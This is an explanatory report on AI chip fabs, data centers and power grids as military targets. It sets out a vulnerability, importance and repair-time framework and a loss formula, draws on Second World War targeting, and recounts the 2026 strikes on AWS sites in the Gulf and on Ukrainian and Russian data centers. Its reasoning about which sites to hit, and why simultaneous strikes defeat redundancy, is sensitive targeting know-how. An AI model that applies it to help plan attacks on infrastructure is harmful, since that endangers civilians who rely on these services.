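# Chip factories, data centers and power grids as military targets in a conflict over AI

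## The chip factories, data centers and power supply that AI depends on

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on chip factories, data centers and power grids, which may become military targets in a war or a severe crisis between states. AI software is easy to move, but the facilities that produce and run it are large, expensive and fixed in place, and a small number of companies and countries own most of them. The danger to them was largely theoretical until 2026, when attacks damaged data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia. Connor Martin, who discusses those attacks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, writes that data centers are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are costly and laborious to build.

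### From the chip factory to the power plant

The AI supply chain begins at a fab, a factory that makes semiconductor chips by building up circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The industry names each generation of its manufacturing process by a number of nanometers, and smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips. AI chips for data centers come from the 3, 4 and 5 nanometer generations. Fabs cannot make these chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with light of very short wavelength, according to *The chip landscape*, a survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The survey's dataset includes only 48 fabs that can make advanced logic chips, meaning processors from generations below 20 nanometers, and nearly all of them make nothing else. These fabs can process an average of 72,000 wafers a month, against 47,000 for fabs that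 make older kinds of logic chip, because their equipment is so expensive that firms need high volumes to pay for it.

A finished AI chip combines several components. The research group Epoch AI tracks three of them in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026): advanced logic, memory, and advanced packaging, which joins the other parts into one unit. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and other companies manufacture them.

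Operators mount the chips in server racks, tall cabinets that also hold memory and network equipment. A data center is a building or campus full of these racks, with its own power and cooling systems, and it may serve ordinary cloud customers, AI or both. A modern AI rack holds up to 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which describes the company's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and near Atlanta. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. At Fairwater, liquid flows through metal plates against the chips, carries the heat to a very large chiller plant, and returns to the racks in a closed loop.

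Electricity reaches the campus through a substation, where transformers lower its voltage, and then passes through several more converters before reaching the chip. The large power transformers on the high-voltage grid are custom-built and slow to replace. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports, using International Energy Agency figures, that waiting times for these transformers and for power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Some campuses also have their own power plants. The Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, has natural gas turbines beside its substations.

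If the main supply fails, batteries and diesel generators normally take over. AI sites often have less of this backup than an ordinary cloud data center. Microsoft saved money and time at Atlanta by leaving out on-site generation and battery backup for the GPUs, because it judged the local grid reliable enough. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for studying these sites notes that backup capacity well below peak demand is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. The companies made this choice with ordinary grid faults in mind, and it makes commercial sense where outages are rare and short, since engineers can restart an interrupted training job from a saved copy.

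### Training, inference and model weights

The processing capacity of these racks is called compute. AI companies use it mainly for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. Training produces numbers called model weights, which are then used in inference. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file, but they are useless without chips to run them on.

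Training is the harder of the two to spread out. The chips take a large batch of data and work out how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. They then pool their results, update the weights and begin the next batch. In the standard method every chip must have the same weights before the next step can start, so one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research calculated that if each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips will have a failure about every 13 seconds. In the team's simulation of a cluster that size, a conventional training run did useful work only 40% of the time, even when it could shrink to leave out the broken parts.

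The team's remedy was to divide the chips into groups that train separately. Each group trains for a number of steps on its own share of the data, while a central program collects the changes in its weights piece by piece, averages them with the other groups' changes and sends back a merged version. The program moves on once a minimum number of groups have sent their changes, and a group that has stopped is left out of the average until it recovers. With 16 groups, useful work in the simulation rose to 86%, and the models were about as good as those from standard training. The team simulated the failures of millions of chips but trained on thousands, so the result at full scale is a projection. The work dealt with faulty hardware, but the same design would limit the damage if a building housing one group lost power, provided the central program kept running.

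Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a hypothetical case in which 23 data centers in the eastern United States train a model together. The data centers sit next to existing gas power plants, are connected by a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber-optic cable, and draw 10 gigawatts in total. The example uses the standard training method, which keeps all sites synchronized.

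- The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in batches of 1.1 billion, which requires about 1.8 million updates.
- To finish in 100 days, the sites have roughly 4.8 seconds for each update.
- If communication may add at most 5% to that, they have about a quarter of a second to exchange results.
- A signal needs only 24 thousandths of a second to travel 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The rest of the quarter-second is enough to send the data, given links some 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

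Epoch AI calculates that such a network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers themselves. Companies have already begun linking distant sites. Nvidia has tested training between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft has linked its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and a manager quoted in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites working on one job. A large training run therefore no longer needs a single campus. It still needs big sites, each with tens of thousands of closely connected chips, and private fiber between them, because an ordinary internet connection would be far too slow.

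Inference is much easier to divide, because separate copies of a model can answer separate users without exchanging data. Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model from Meta, has two trillion weights, which would take up two terabytes at one byte each. One of Microsoft's racks has more than 14 terabytes of pooled memory, so a single rack could hold the whole model. An operator can keep copies of such a model in many cities, and losing one building would reduce capacity but leave the model intact. In training, companies now use much of their compute to have a model generate practice data or attempt tasks for a score. Epoch AI considers this work easier to spread over distant sites than the first stage of training on text.

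### How few sites, companies and countries

The largest AI data centers can now draw as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives estimates for November 2026. The largest is Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee is next at about 946 megawatts, then Stargate Abilene at about 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws around 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures cover only the computing hardware. With cooling and other overheads, at the ratio Epoch AI assumes for companies like Amazon, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 megawatts at its peak. The estimates are rough, and Epoch AI expects four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They also measure how much power a site can draw, which may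 be more than it uses on a given day.

Bigger sites are under construction.

| Site | Planned computing power (megawatts) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 2027 |

Since mid-2024, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The money at stake at one site has grown with it. Using its cost model, Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of computing power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities.

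Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese campus in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of power for computing, and estimates its computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centers of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

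Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI reports that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts its share of the most advanced chips of all kinds at over 90%. That figure is the company's share, though writers often quote it as Taiwan's. TSMC also has fabs abroad, so the island's own share must be somewhat lower. The OECD, which counts capacity by location, estimates that Taiwan can produce 1.55 million wafers of advanced logic a month, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. But this category includes chips several generations old, so it probably understates Taiwan's lead in the processes that AI chips need.

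Taiwan's lead in advanced chipmaking will narrow slowly. Tom's Hardware reports in *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* that TSMC plans to have about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips in Arizona once its factories there are complete. That leaves most of this capacity in Taiwan, where the company plans another 13 advanced chip factories and packaging plants, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

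### Why the sites cluster

Part of the reason is that chips training a model together exchange data constantly, and longer cables add delay. Microsoft gave its Fairwater buildings two stories to shorten the cables between racks. Dense racks also need liquid cooling, and the large cooling plant they require only makes sense at a large site.

Electricity matters as much. A company can build a data center in 18 to 36 months, but Song and colleagues give 5 to 10 years for the grid work needed to connect it. Developers therefore crowd into places where a strong connection is available. Virginia, the largest American hub, is much larger than the hubs in northern Europe and Asia. Their table lists 11,300 megawatts of data centers in operation in Virginia and another 37,500 planned, compared with 1,290 in operation in London and 1,200 in Tokyo. New projects are also easier to build where fiber is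 already in place and trained technicians live nearby. Building a dozen scattered campuses instead of one means negotiating permits with local authorities a dozen times, searching for skilled labor in each place, and relying on more network links that can break.

Power shortages give companies a reason to spread AI training over more sites. Few places can supply several gigawatts to one customer. Among the American gas plants on Epoch AI's list, the largest spare capacity was about 800 megawatts. Utilities also often prefer several medium-sized customers to a single enormous one that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI expects companies to take the largest single sites they can get and to spread a training run over many sites only when those run out. If that is right, the number of important sites will grow, and each will still be very large.

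### Why the sites are easy to find

An AI data center that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. Epoch AI, a private research group, maps data centers from commercial satellite images, building and air-quality permits, news reports and the companies' own announcements. Many are recognizable by the chillers and fans that remove their heat, which stand outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph them. The same images show generators and substations. Even free, low-resolution satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, so a large campus is public knowledge well before it opens.

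Outsiders can locate a great deal of AI capacity without knowing which company's model depends on which building. Companies often keep their rental agreements secret, and one campus may train a model, answer users and run unrelated work at the same time. Some of Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious cooling equipment from above, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its database misses smaller sites. Epoch AI's December 2026 estimate puts the database's coverage at 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%.

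In September 2026 that database listed 86 sites, which together may hold close to half of the world's AI compute. One company, with most of its fabs on one island, made almost all of the leading chips. This concentration could either invite attack or discourage it.

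## Vulnerability, importance and repair time as separate properties of a target

Whether destroying a data center would achieve anything depends on three properties of the site. Its vulnerability is how easily an attacker can damage it. Its importance is how much capability depends on it. Its repair time is how long the owner needs to restore that capability, at the same site or elsewhere. Discussions of AI infrastructure often confuse these properties and assume that a vulnerable site is also important and slow to repair.

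People who plan attacks have long considered vulnerability, importance and repair time separately. In September 1942, a few economists in London began choosing German targets for American bombers as the Enemy Objectives Unit. Rostow, in *Waging Economic Warfare From London*, recalls that the unit asked how large each proposed attack's effect would be within its sector, how soon the front line would feel it, how long it would last, and what it would do to the fighting as opposed to the economy. The US Food and Drug Administration's *CARVER + Shock Primer* (2009) makes similar distinctions for defensive purposes. It defines vulnerability as the ease of carrying out an attack, effect as the percentage of a system's output damaged by an attack on one facility, and recuperability as the time the system needs to regain its productivity. By this definition of effect, the effect of losing one plant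 shrinks as more plants make the same product.

A site can have one of these properties without the others. If forty data centers do the same work, each may be easy to damage, but very little depends on any one of them. A grid control center behind hardened walls is hard to damage, though a whole region relies on it. A large power transformer can take over a year to replace but matter little if a second one beside it can carry the full load. In the Second World War, the American air commander Carl Spaatz argued against bombing rail yards because the Germans could repair the minimum essential lines overnight, so military supplies would keep moving.

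Vulnerability and repair time also have different remedies. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, distinguish measures that make a power grid sturdier, such as replacing wooden poles with steel or concrete ones, from measures that help it recover. Some measures do both, but others help with one and hinder the other.

### A simple measure of loss

Importance and repair time can go into one formula:

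**loss = max(0, f − s) × T**

Here f is the share of capacity that an attack destroys, s is the spare share that can take over, and T is the repair time. The "max" sets the loss at zero when the spare capacity covers the damage. A more vulnerable system has a higher f for the same effort by the attacker.

Suppose a firm runs six equal sites at full load and has idle capacity elsewhere equal to one site. Repairs take nine months. If the firm loses one site, f and s are both one-sixth, so it loses no output. If it loses three, f is one-half, and the shortfall is one-half minus one-sixth, or one-third of its capacity. Over nine months, that adds up to three months of full output.

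Wartime analysts called s "cushion", a term their work introduced to air intelligence, according to *Beginnings of Air Targeting*, a history published by the CIA. Rostow's colleagues looked for cushion that a list of factories would not show, such as civilian production that Germany could divert to the army, or stocks of finished goods that could be used while repairs were made.

The formula is crude. It assumes that every damaged site reopens on the same day. If the invented firm could reopen one site every three months, its loss would fall by half, to one and a half months' output. The formula also treats all output as equally valuable, although a firm under attack would drop its least urgent work first. And it ignores stocks, which can delay the harm, as when a fab is lost but data centers keep running the chips they already have.

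### Why plans made for accidents fail under attack

If three of the same firm's sites fail in separate accidents, and it repairs each one before the next fails, it loses no output. It would lose three months of output if the same physical damage happened to all three at once.

Engineers have good reason to plan for failures one at a time. If each of the six sites were out of action one day in a hundred, and they failed independently, three or more would be down together on about one day in 140 years. Few firms would pay for reserves against that. But the calculation doesn't apply to an attack, because an attacker can hit three sites on the same night.

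Commercial cloud services follow the same logic. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centers meant to fail independently. AWS's *Zonal services*, a guide for customers, gives the example of a service that needs six servers and runs in three zones. It advises renting nine, three in each zone, so that six remain if one zone fails. The customer therefore pays for 50% more servers than the service needs on a normal day. If two zones failed, only three of the six servers it needs would remain.

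The failures do not have to happen at the same time, as long as each comes before the owner has repaired the last. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a drone strike damaged AWS equipment there in March, and that disruption in a second zone in April took the whole region offline. AWS said the damage exceeded what even its multi-zone services are designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

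Power grids have a similar weakness. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) describes American standards that required a grid to survive the failure of one major line, or of certain related pairs, without a significant outage. The council warned that attackers could do far more damage than this and, unlike a hurricane, could target the most important substations.

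A large attack can also lengthen repairs. The council expected one to quickly exhaust the small stock of spare transformers, with little manufacturing capacity worldwide to replace them. If the invented firm faced a similar shortage and its repairs took 15 months instead of nine, it would lose five months' output if three sites were knocked out.

### What a strike destroys and what it leaves

A successful strike on an AI data center destroys buildings, chips and power equipment, and it delays the owner. The algorithms, most of the staff who know how to use them, and any model weights that the company has copied elsewhere usually survive. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue on these grounds that attacks might not stop a rival's AI project, because it could rebuild its data centers or move the training to other facilities.

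Data survives the loss of a data center only if it has been copied elsewhere. In September 2026 AWS said that it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or in one zone in the United Arab Emirates. Most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them. AI companies can back up their models cheaply, since even a very large model takes up only a few terabytes.

Because so much survives, a strike is more likely to cause delay than denial. Delay means the victim gets a capability later than it planned, while denial means it never gets the capability, or gets it too late to matter. (Strategists use "deterrence by denial" differently, to mean discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail.) In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney counts Chinese attacks on American AI as effective if they delay development by at least six months.

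The delay caused by an attack shrinks over time if new chips keep arriving. If a country's compute doubles every year through new deliveries, an attack that destroys half of it sets the country back a year. If deliveries continue on schedule, the country regains its old level in about seven months without repairing anything. It is about five months behind its original plan a year after the attack, and a little over two months behind after two years. This recovery depends on the fabs that make the new chips. If they stop as well, the country has to rely on repairs and the compute it has left.

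Knowledge spreads while a target is being repaired. Sytsma (2026) observes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve. A state that loses its data centers this year may therefore need fewer chips to reach the same capability later. The argument is weaker for a strike on the leading project before it has demonstrated anything, because the victim then has no known result to copy.

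A delay can still be worth a great deal to an attacker. Assessments of the bombing of German aircraft factories differ sharply. Rostow reports that fighter production at the well-known plants rose from 381 aircraft in January 1943 to 1,050 in July. American bombers then attacked, the Germans dispersed the work, and production fell to 560 by December. It recovered during 1944. A former director of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, writing in Outlook India, cites that recovery and calls the attacks on aircraft plants "sadly useless". Rostow, who had helped to choose targets and had a stake in the answer, judges the attacks by whether the Allies controlled the air when they landed in France in June 1944, which they did.

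The recovered factories did Germany little good because the bombers had moved on to oil. Production of aircraft fuel fell from 180,000 tons in March 1944 to 10,000 in September, and the air force could no longer train its pilots or fly the new planes. Counting rebuilt factories would have overstated German air power. Counting rebuilt data centers could mislead in the same way, because a data center is idle until it has chips and a grid connection, so its repair time depends on whichever part arrives last.

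### A data center, a fab and a transformer compared

| | Vulnerability | Importance | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data center | High: large, fixed and mostly above ground | Low if many sites share the work, high if it hosts most of a training run | Weeks or months if the owner can use chips elsewhere, otherwise years |
| Leading-edge fab | High: large and fixed, with delicate equipment | Very high, since few others can make the same chips, but felt only as new chips fail to arrive | Probably years |
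| Large power transformer | High: often outdoors and unguarded | Low if other equipment can carry the load, high if a campus or city depends on it | Months or years, much less with a suitable spare |

Chip factories, data centers and power grids are all easy to damage, so an attacker choosing a target, or a government deciding which to protect first, cannot rely on vulnerability alone. The three differ in importance and repair time, and most of those differences depend on whether replacements exist elsewhere. A damaged transformer, for example, can be replaced sooner if there is a suitable spare in a warehouse. There is rarely spare capacity to replace a leading-edge fab, because TSMC makes almost all the leading AI chips and its fabs are expensive to leave idle.

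Repair time is hardest to estimate for data centers. Song and colleagues' figure of 18 to 36 months for building one is a rough upper limit if the grid connection survives. If the connection is lost, new grid work could take longer than the building. Six months after the strikes in the Gulf, AWS was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and had promised only another update on Bahrain in early 2027. Many of its customers had recovered much sooner by moving to other regions.

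### Copied training runs, dispersed fleets and scarce chips

Suppose a company plans to train a model for 100 days on one campus. Every night its engineers send a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, to another city. On day 60 an attack destroys the campus. The company loses at most one day's training, but it needs new chips. If it finds an equally large cluster after 30 days, the model arrives about a month late. If the cluster it finds after 30 days is only half as fast, the remaining 40 days of training take 80, and the model is about 70 days late. If the engineers had kept their checkpoints on the campus, the company would also have lost the first 60 days' work.

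The campus in this example is vulnerable and important, and rebuilding it might take years, but its loss causes a delay of only a month or two. A real company's delay would depend on who owns the other large clusters and whether they would give them up. There may be only a handful of sites suitable for the very largest training runs, all of them already in use.

An inference fleet spread over several continents is much harder to disable. With 40 equal sites and a tenth of capacity in reserve, a company could lose four sites without reducing service. Losing ten would leave it short by 15% of its total capacity. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Those targets include more than inference sites, and an attacker seeking only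 partial damage would not need to hit them all. Real sites also vary widely in size, so the ten largest might hold half a fleet's capacity. The reserve may also disappear at the busiest hour of the day. AWS warns its customers that traffic from a failed zone can overwhelm the remaining servers before new ones have started.

When chips are scarce, a small loss of compute can add up to a large loss of output. If a country loses 10% of its compute beyond what its reserves cover, and cannot replace it for five years, it loses the equivalent of six months' output. That is twice what the invented firm lost when half its sites went down. Russia may be in a similar position. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Russia cannot easily replace the Nvidia chips in the Yandex data centers that Ukraine struck in October 2026. The same strikes barely affect the worldwide AI race, so a site's importance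 also depends on whose capability is being considered.

Even this would only delay a government, which could take chips from commercial users and give them to the project it cares about most, much as Germany diverted civilian production to its army. It could also smuggle chips in, rent compute abroad or make inferior chips at home. To turn the delay into denial, an attacker would have to block all of these routes and keep them blocked while the compute needed for a given capability kept falling.

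## Data centers attacked in the wars of 2026

In 2026 data centers were attacked from the air in two wars. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain from March onward, and in the autumn Russia and Ukraine hit each other's data centers. The main precedent was a Russian cruise missile attack on a Ukrainian government data center early in the 2022 invasion, which Microsoft described in a report that June.

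The attacks of 2026 provide evidence of actual losses and repair times, but the record has gaps. The data center companies know most about the damage and have commercial reasons to say little. Armies announce that they have destroyed their targets, but often nobody else can check. Outside experts have mostly had to infer the damage from how data centers work.

### The Gulf strikes of March 1

The first attacks came at the start of an American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Markovic reports that Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases, and that its drones struck two AWS data centers in the UAE on March 1. Another drone came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it.

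AWS disclosed the cause of its UAE outage in stages. It first described a localized power problem, according to DroneXL (2026). Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by ‘objects’* (2026) reports that the company then said "objects" had started a fire, which led the authorities to cut power to two clusters. Late on Monday the company confirmed that the objects were drones. Sources disagree about when the strikes happened. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense institute, puts them before sunrise, while DroneXL puts the first at about 4 a.m. Pacific time, which was mid-afternoon in the UAE.

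AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, so the strikes could also affect servers that no drone hit. AWS protects its sites with guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but Chan (2026) points out in *Iran's revenge* that these measures keep out intruders and do nothing against missiles. According to Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, cooling units and generators also stand in the open, so a data center can go offline while its server halls are intact.

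The Nation Thailand reported that two of the three AWS zones in the UAE were still significantly impaired early on March 3. The third was operating normally, though some services there suffered indirect effects. AWS's advice to customers allows for the loss of only one zone. Chan reports that all the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometers of each other, which keeps the delay between them short. They are usually far enough apart that a single fire or flood damages only one, but a country launching drones can reach them all.

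The services that failed were mostly civilian. Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported significant outages, and the ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem went down, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that, according to AWS, government bodies also relied on the affected services. The disruption did not spread far beyond the region. Chan contrasts it with earlier software failures at AWS, which caused outages around the world.

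AWS told its customers to carry out their disaster plans and restore their systems from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. By late Tuesday the company was reporting progress with repairs in the UAE, but it had also warned that recovery would be prolonged because the damage was physical. Recovery did take longer than the early progress suggested.

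### Iran's reasons and its target lists

Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and meant to find out how such centers support enemy military and intelligence work. If an enemy's operations falter after a strike, the attacker learns that the site mattered to them. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which carried out the strikes, later said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

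The accusation has some basis. Kahn writes that the American military runs part of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. It is unclear whether any of that work ran in the Gulf. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and nobody has shown publicly that the strikes interrupted American military computing. Fars reported that Iran targeted the one site that AWS says no drone hit directly, but the drone may have missed.

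RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the two UAE sites. Iranian weapons had hit other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely, and a data center is a large target. But RUSI thinks it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used those buildings for military work. Cloud companies don't publish which customers run what in which building, and customers can move their work between regions. Iran would therefore have had little confidence that the strikes would weaken its enemies' forces.

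RUSI suggests that Iran could expect other benefits even without knowing what was on the servers. Gulf governments have spent heavily to attract American technology companies, and drone strikes damage the region's reputation as a safe place to invest. Losses at those companies can also hurt the American stock market. And when banking and payment apps stop working, ordinary people feel the effects of the war. If this reading is right, hiding which servers do military work does little to protect a data center, because an attacker might want to hit it solely because of its owner's nationality. Whether such a site is a lawful target depends on how armed forces use it.

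After the March strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain* reports that on April 1 Iran announced it would begin attacking American technology companies in the region and named 18 firms, including Apple, Intel, Tesla and the Emirati AI company G42. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran also singled out Stargate UAE. That planned campus in Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, so Iran had moved from threatening general cloud services to threatening a site meant for advanced AI.

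### Bahrain in April and July

The IRGC acted on the threat almost at once. On April 2 it said it had "targeted and destroyed" Amazon's cloud center in Bahrain in retaliation for the "assassinations" of Iranians, according to Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). It called this its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms, which seems inconsistent with its claim to have attacked Amazon deliberately in March.

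Other evidence supports part of the April claim. Bahrain's interior ministry said crews were fighting a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack, but did not name the company. A person familiar with the situation told the *Financial Times* that the strike had damaged Amazon's operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Regional outlets identified the site as a building in Hamala that is owned by the telecom company Batelco and houses AWS equipment. The IRGC also said it had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, which Dubai's government denied (Tom's Hardware, *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*).

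The disruption of a second zone in April took AWS's whole Bahrain region offline. On April 30, AWS said its UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications either, two months after reporting progress there.

Heavy fighting between Iran and the United States resumed in July. *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reports that on July 21 the IRGC claimed to have "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. The IRGC described the attack as a response to an American strike the day before on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. Bahrain, the United States and Amazon had not responded when the report appeared, and AWS's status page still showed its April update the next day. The claim is weak evidence of new damage, because the IRGC had already announced the destruction of Amazon's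 Bahrain center in April and the region had been offline since then. If the missiles did land, their main effect was probably to reduce AWS's chances of repairing what was left.

On September 15, AWS gave its fullest account of the losses, saying it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region or in one UAE zone. These losses do not match the direct hits of March. According to DroneXL, the drones struck two UAE zones, but AWS is still working on one of them. In Bahrain, where AWS had reported only a near miss in March, customers without copies elsewhere lost all the data they stored there.

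Some customers moved to another region without needing a backup. Haranas reports that they copied out data that remained accessible after the strikes. Users of a damaged data center may therefore be able to rescue their data before a later attack or equipment failure destroys it.

### Russian strikes on Kyiv's data centers

Russia had often hit Ukrainian telecommunications before it began a concentrated campaign against data centers. A strike in July 2026 damaged one of Kyiv's main data centers and disrupted several internet providers, according to *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026). In early September, Russian strikes damaged buildings of Kyivstar, the country's largest telecom operator, but its services kept running.

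Russian drones hit several sites in Kyiv on September 23, and around 100,000 households in the city and the surrounding region had internet problems, Ukraine's digital ministry said. The provider Utels reported that a data center housing its core network equipment was damaged and lost power, but most of its customers were back online in about two hours. Another provider, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half of its network. A third, Crazy Network, reported a strike on a central traffic exchange and outages as far away as Vinnytsia and the Khmelnytskyi region. The day's attacks on Kyiv, which also hit homes and a historic market, killed two people and injured at least 43.

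Later that week, on September 25, Russia also hit an office building that contains a data center of the telecom company Datagroup, which said that backup sites kept all its services running. The next day a strike on another office building forced a Cosmonova data center to shut down, interrupting several television channels, as Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports.

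Russia's Defense Ministry justified the campaign by saying that the data centers handled intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. It alleged that two Kyiv facilities, New-Telco and United DC, served Ukraine's Defense Ministry and security agencies. Antoniuk notes that nobody could verify this independently and that Ukraine had not confirmed hits on either site. The Russian ministry then posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox", which suggests that disrupting military intelligence may not have been its only aim.

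Ukrainians described the purpose differently. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha called the data centers critical civilian infrastructure and said that people rely on the internet for warnings of incoming missiles. The founder of MiroHost, a web-hosting company that lost its facility, said that Russia wanted to disrupt businesses and spread panic. These explanations could all be true, because different kinds of customers often share a data center. The civilian effects are well documented, but no public evidence shows what the strikes did to Ukraine's armed forces.

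The strikes also left Ukraine connected to the internet. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to the president, said on September 24 that such attacks could not cut the country off completely. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian missile strike permanently shuts down Datagroup data center* (2026) lists ten facilities or sets of equipment that Russia had damaged by October 19, including the hardware of the hosting company CityHost. Some entries may describe the same building, but the list still shows that many separate companies and sites carried Kyiv's traffic.

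### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

In October, Ukraine struck five Russian data centers in 11 days. Three belonged to Yandex, Russia's leading technology company, which runs a search engine, a taxi service and a large cloud business. The other two served Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, and the social network VKontakte. The dates come mainly from *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The details of Yandex's computers come from *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), an article from the outlet T-invariant that Meduza published in translation.

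| Date in October | Location | What the site housed |
|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Two Yandex supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| Night of 8–9 | Kaluga | Yandex's largest data center |
| Night of 10–11 | Vladimir | A third Yandex supercomputer, Galushkin |
| 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank's data center and AI hub |
| 18 | St. Petersburg | A data center serving VKontakte |

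ABC News describes the strikes as part of a contest in which each country attacks the other's vital infrastructure, and notes that they came soon after Russia attacked data centers in Ukraine. The strikes disrupted banking, online shopping, ride-hailing and location services across Russia. Yandex's virtual assistant, Alisa, and several AI chatbots had lasting problems. Some commercial courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings.

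Yandex had rehearsed for the loss of one of its six data centers, but three were hit within four days. Russian air defenses near the sites failed for reasons that were unclear at the time. An analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia has too few air defense systems to defend such a large country.

Russia hit Datagroup again overnight on October 19, when a ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment and infrastructure at one of the company's data centers. Datagroup said the site could never reopen. No employees were hurt, and the company continued to serve its clients from backup sites.

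### Soot, supercomputers and chips that Russia cannot easily replace

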